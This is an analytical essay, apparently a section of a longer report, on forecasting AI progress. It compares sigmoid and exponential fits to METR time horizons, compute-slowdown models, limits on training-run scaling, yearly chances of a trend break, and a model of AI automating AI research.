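A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the curve's inflection point, had a time horizon of one and a half to two hours, depending on the task set, so the curve implies a ceiling of three to four hours. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They used newer and harder tasks, but that is very unlikely to explain a difference of about sevenfold or more.

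The sigmoid had looked excellent on past data, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve predicts 100 minutes for a model with a horizon of 120, the squared error is 400. If it predicts 6 seconds for a model with a horizon of one minute, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared error is only 0.8. So a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the few newest models, and a slight levelling off among them is enough to produce a ceiling.

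Ge and colleagues used the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They also present a model that multiplies two abilities, one from the base model and one from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They prove that a series of such technologies can keep overall growth close to exponential for a while, until the last one matures and progress levels off. This is a precise version of renewal, and it implies that growth depends on new methods continuing to arrive.

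In that model, reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026, after which its contribution to the time horizon can at most double. METR's November estimate, a doubling about every 3.6 months, shows no such slowdown so far. Some other forecasters expected a milder slowdown, with the doubling time returning to seven months by the end of 2026, because RL would use too large a share of compute to keep growing as fast. That slowdown had not appeared by late November either.

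Anyone who watches a trend closely will raise some false alarms. Suppose a forecaster tests a steady trend every quarter for five years and announces a break whenever the slope seems to have changed by two standard errors. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so if the twenty tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Requiring three standard errors would cut that to about 5%. Successive tests share data, so the true chances are lower. In the earlier example, the 2024 increase would have passed the stricter test with six models instead of five, only ten weeks later.

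## Forecasting models that tie the curve to its inputs

Forecasters deal with the risk of a shortage or a break in three main ways. They can extend the time trend and assume that inputs will keep arriving as before. They can forecast each input separately and calculate how much progress it allows. Or they can give the curve a probability of continuing and divide the remaining probability among alternatives.

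### Extending the time trend

The best argument for extending the trend is that it already reflects many changes of method. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, uses this argument against people who expected better RL tasks to push progress above trend. The trend has stayed straight because of many hard-won advances, a lot of which looked like breakthroughs to the people who made them. Progress would have slowed without them, so a forecaster who adds the next advance on top of the trend counts it twice. Companies also keep moving money and staff to whatever works best, and when one line of research fades, they can usually find another that is only slightly less productive.

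This approach has worked well for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its record scores have stayed fairly close to Epoch AI's line since September 2024, while developers changed the balance of pretraining, RL and inference. A broad index like this can keep rising when one input replaces another. The approach would have failed for OpenAI's pretraining loss, which better RL can't lower. Based on Cotra and Denain's two slopes, a forecast that extended the old line from February 2026 would have been about 0.10 too high nine months later, an error nearly as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5.

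The main objection is that people forget the cases where no substitute arrived. Forecasters still chart the trends that continued, but few people now chart processor clock rates, which stalled. The same bias affects records of research. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a METR note from April 2026, looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's history lists only the ideas that worked, so nobody can tell from it how many failed or whether the failure rate is rising, which would be an early sign that ideas are running out.

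Redwood Research concedes that advances could peter out, and adds that a steady supply of them was possible because the effort spent on AI grew exponentially. The record shows that AI progress continues after a method is exhausted when total resources are growing fast, but it contains almost no evidence about what happens when they grow slowly.

A trend forecaster also has to choose a slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. It would arrive only seven months sooner if o1's true horizon were twice as long, but 2.4 years sooner if the doubling time were half as long.

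### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how the time horizon should respond if compute growth falls. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods, A. They also assume that methods improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

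where E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and the model settles into this pattern within months when compute is growing quickly. If training and experiments take constant shares of total compute, then

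growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

with all growth rates in logarithms. The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The team estimated γ at about 0.45 and took λ/β as 0.95 from earlier work, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. Compute that grows fourfold a year then lengthens the horizon 3.4-fold a year, and twofold growth lengthens it 1.8-fold.

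To check that γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with nearly the same methods throughout. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced parameters and text. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude in compute, but the line flattens a little at the top of that range.

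Their forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. When the team allowed γ to decline with scale, as it might given the flattening, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

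The model treats experiment compute as the only limit on research, an assumption that rules out a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI on a fixed stock of chips. Including human researchers in the model changes little. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Compute growth hasn't yet slowed enough to test the model's central prediction, but Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that the horizon doubles steadily every seven months no longer holds. From o3's two hours in April 2025, that pace would give about 13 hours in November 2026, half the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues estimated for the best public models. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year. At the old ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, compute would also have had to grow roughly tenfold a year, but OpenAI's compute spending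 has grown threefold. So the ratio can change by a factor of two within a couple of years when a new method appears.

The faster pace also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working month around September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

A correct forecast of the benchmark could still mislead about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by 18 months at the current doubling rate, or almost three years at the old one. Naam finds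 that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the lag.

### How large training runs can get

Slower compute growth is only a scenario without an estimate of the supply of inputs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, they would reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The paper estimated four limits on this growth separately.

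| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million, in units of Nvidia's H100 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

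(Latency is the minimum time that each training step takes, however many chips share the work.)

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit reached. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI also expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

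A training run needs all these inputs at once, so the chance of having enough of every input is lower than the chance for each input alone. If power and chips each had an independent 80% chance of being sufficient for a run of a given size, the chance that both would be sufficient is only 64%.

So far the supply forecast looks sound. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 operations in mid-2030, it would have used 2 × 10^26 in mid-2025, and Grok 4 used more than twice that. Chip supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. In 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that the trends in compute, data, energy and investment could all continue to the end of the decade.

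The link between compute and capability has held up less well. Epoch AI suggested that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations might bring an advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Since then, the best models have often used far less training compute than the largest runs.

Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for such runs. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay by Nesov (2025), projects their cost. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year and their cost about 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become enormously profitable. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take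 until about 2050.

If Whitfill and colleagues' rule still held, compute growth of 1.4-fold a year would double time horizons only every 28 months. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay expects growth closer to 1.56-fold, partly because chip makers would have to accept lower profits. At that rate, time horizons would double every 21 months, still far longer than 3.6 months.

The slowdown might also take a while to show. Another participant expects that a sharp fall in compute growth by 2029 would not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn to use the clusters they already have, and the existing stock of compute still supports new experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out this delay.

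Forecasting inputs one at a time can also miss how they interact, since a method that eases the compute shortage can make text run short sooner. Many developers save compute with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Nesov cites measurements in which a model that uses one parameter in 32 needs about six times as much text per active parameter as an ordinary one. He estimates that training such a model with 5 × 10^28 operations would take 1,400 trillion tokens, well beyond the usable stock of text.

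### Gains that happen only once

In May 2025 Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated when growth in reinforcement learning (RL) compute, one source of progress, should slow. OpenAI had increased its compute for reasoning training tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. DeepSeek's comparable model, R1, had used about 6 × 10^23 operations for RL, while the largest training runs used more than 10^26 in total. If leading developers were near R1's level, RL compute could grow by about 2.2 orders of magnitude before it matched the largest runs, which would take seven to eleven months at a tenfold increase every three to five months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

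Nesov argues that capabilities improved unusually fast while RL compute was still easy to multiply, and that the older trend resumes once RL takes as much compute as pretraining. The gain is permanent but happens only once, so on a chart the new line runs parallel to the old one, shifted to an earlier date. Nesov put the shift at less than a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from February 2026, puts it at two years. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times as long as they would be with doublings every seven months, and the slower trend would need two more years to reach the same length.

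Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach nearly 28,000 hours after three more years at the present pace, or about 14 years of one person's work. At the older pace, it would reach about 950 hours, or less than six months of work.

The February post predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026, but it had not slowed by late November. Outsiders may have underestimated how much further RL could scale, since no leading developer publishes how much compute it uses for RL. Epoch AI had acknowledged that data and methods might account for most of the progress in reasoning, in which case slower growth in RL compute would matter less.

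It is also possible that another one-time gain took over. OpenAI's pretraining started improving again in February 2026, about when its RL should have been catching up, and gw thinks that improvement came from a backlog too. Two such gains in a row look just like a continuing trend. A commenter on Nesov's essay similarly says that Moore's law probably consisted largely of factors that looked temporary to the people who noticed them.

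The forecast of a return to the older trend is inconsistent, because that trend also included one-time gains, such as the rise in training budgets from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. A forecaster who subtracts the RL gain but keeps the older slope assumes that new one-time gains will arrive as often as they did before 2024. A forecaster who thinks one-time gains have run out should predict slower progress than the older trend.

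Redwood Research doubts that any single correction is very large. It estimated that a fourfold gain in effective compute amounted to only about half a year of progress, and found it hard to imagine companies gaining more than that just by running their largest training runs properly.

### A yearly chance of a break

A mixed forecast gives the curve partial weight. The simplest version assumes that the curve has the same chance, p, of breaking each year. Its weight after n years is the probability that it hasn't yet broken, (1 − p)^n.

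| Yearly chance of a break | Weight after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |

No study has measured this rate for AI loss curves. The closest thing to an estimate is Redwood Research's guess of one massive, trend-breaking advance in AI every ten years, with one every seven or every twenty also reasonable. The guess is based on two events in about two decades, the arrival of deep learning at scale and, less certainly, of large-scale generative pretraining. If such events occur at random, two in twenty years are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 36% a year, which gives a five-year weight between 94% and 11%. The count also includes only massive upward breaks, so it leaves out the acceleration of 2024, which a forecaster of the ECI would have wanted to foresee.

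A break can speed progress up as well as slow it down, and the direction affects the central forecast. On an unbroken line of 14 points a year, the ECI gains 70 points in five years. Suppose the yearly chance of a break is 10% and any break comes halfway through. If every break halves the pace, the average forecast is a gain of 63 points. If half of the breaks halve the pace and the other half double it, the average is 74, slightly above the unbroken line. The forecaster puts the same 59% weight on the curve in both cases, because that is the chance of five years without a break.

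The extreme outcomes come almost entirely from breaks in the trend. For example, in most of the scenarios in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) where AI fully automates AI research before 2028, a fairly large breakthrough has to break the trend first. A forecaster who looked only at the most likely path would have given that outcome hardly any probability.

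A constant rate is convenient but not very realistic, and forecasts of the inputs can improve on it. Someone who agrees with Nesov about budgets might put the chance of a break at 5% in each of the next two years and 20% in each of the three after that. The curve then keeps a weight of 90% after two years but only 46% after five. These numbers are still guesses, but they are about chip orders and company finances, which others can check.

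### Automated research as a new input

AI systems that do AI research would add an input that grows as AI improves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, includes this feedback with only eight parameters. Kwa designed the model as a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33. In that model, one setting for how quickly time-horizon growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2049.

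In Kwa's model the efficiency of methods, S, improves at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β again makes further improvements harder. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles what they accomplish, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The fraction f follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of effective compute, C × S, so it never quite reaches 100%.

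Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then ever more slowly, that human research labour doubles each year until 2029, and that efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. In the median result, automation reaches 99% in 2032. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year (2.6 times 5). With Kwa's middle values, going from 37.5% automation to 99% requires about a two-millionfold increase, which would take roughly 5.7 years at that rate, until the autumn of 2031. Slower growth in the inputs after 2029 accounts for much of the gap between that date and the median.

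The result depends most on how fast extra capability turns into automation and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Kwa describes most of the parameters as educated guesses. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall. He defines a wall as compute and staff growing more slowly from about 2030, no new architecture appearing, and the labs finding nothing new worth spending on.

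Kwa thinks the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. One early check is favourable. With the same middle values, the model implies that AI should have made researchers about 1.9 times as productive by July 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued that month that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, on the grounds that the company was merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. However, Kwa made both estimates, and lines of code are a poor measure of research.

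Kwa's assumed values of α fit less well with METR's assessment that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled, mainly because of AI. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, doubling researchers' productivity raises total research output by only 15%. Even the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report would raise it by 64%. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or something else caused much of the acceleration.

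The feedback widens the forecast upward because small differences in its strength have large effects. Suppose each improvement in methods helps AI systems find another improvement half as large. An initial gain of 10% then leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. If each improvement is 90% as large as the last, the total is ten times the initial gain. At 100% or more, the process continues until some other input stops it. Nobody has measured this ratio well enough to rule out any of these cases.

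It also extends the forecast's range toward slower progress. In Kwa's equation, research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace of improvement. If effort stays flat and β is 0.65, the middle of his range, a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the rate of further improvement to about a fifth of what it was. If companies come to rely on AI for that growth in effort and the models stop improving at research, progress would slow sharply.

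Judgement is the most obvious place for the models to get stuck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to decisions whose results may be unclear for months, such as which research direction to pursue. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, AI could make them at most five times as productive.

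In Whitfill and colleagues' calculation, a growing human staff slightly reduced the effect of slower compute growth. Automated researchers would not reduce it, because they run on the same chips as training and experiments, and a chip shortage would slow all three at once.
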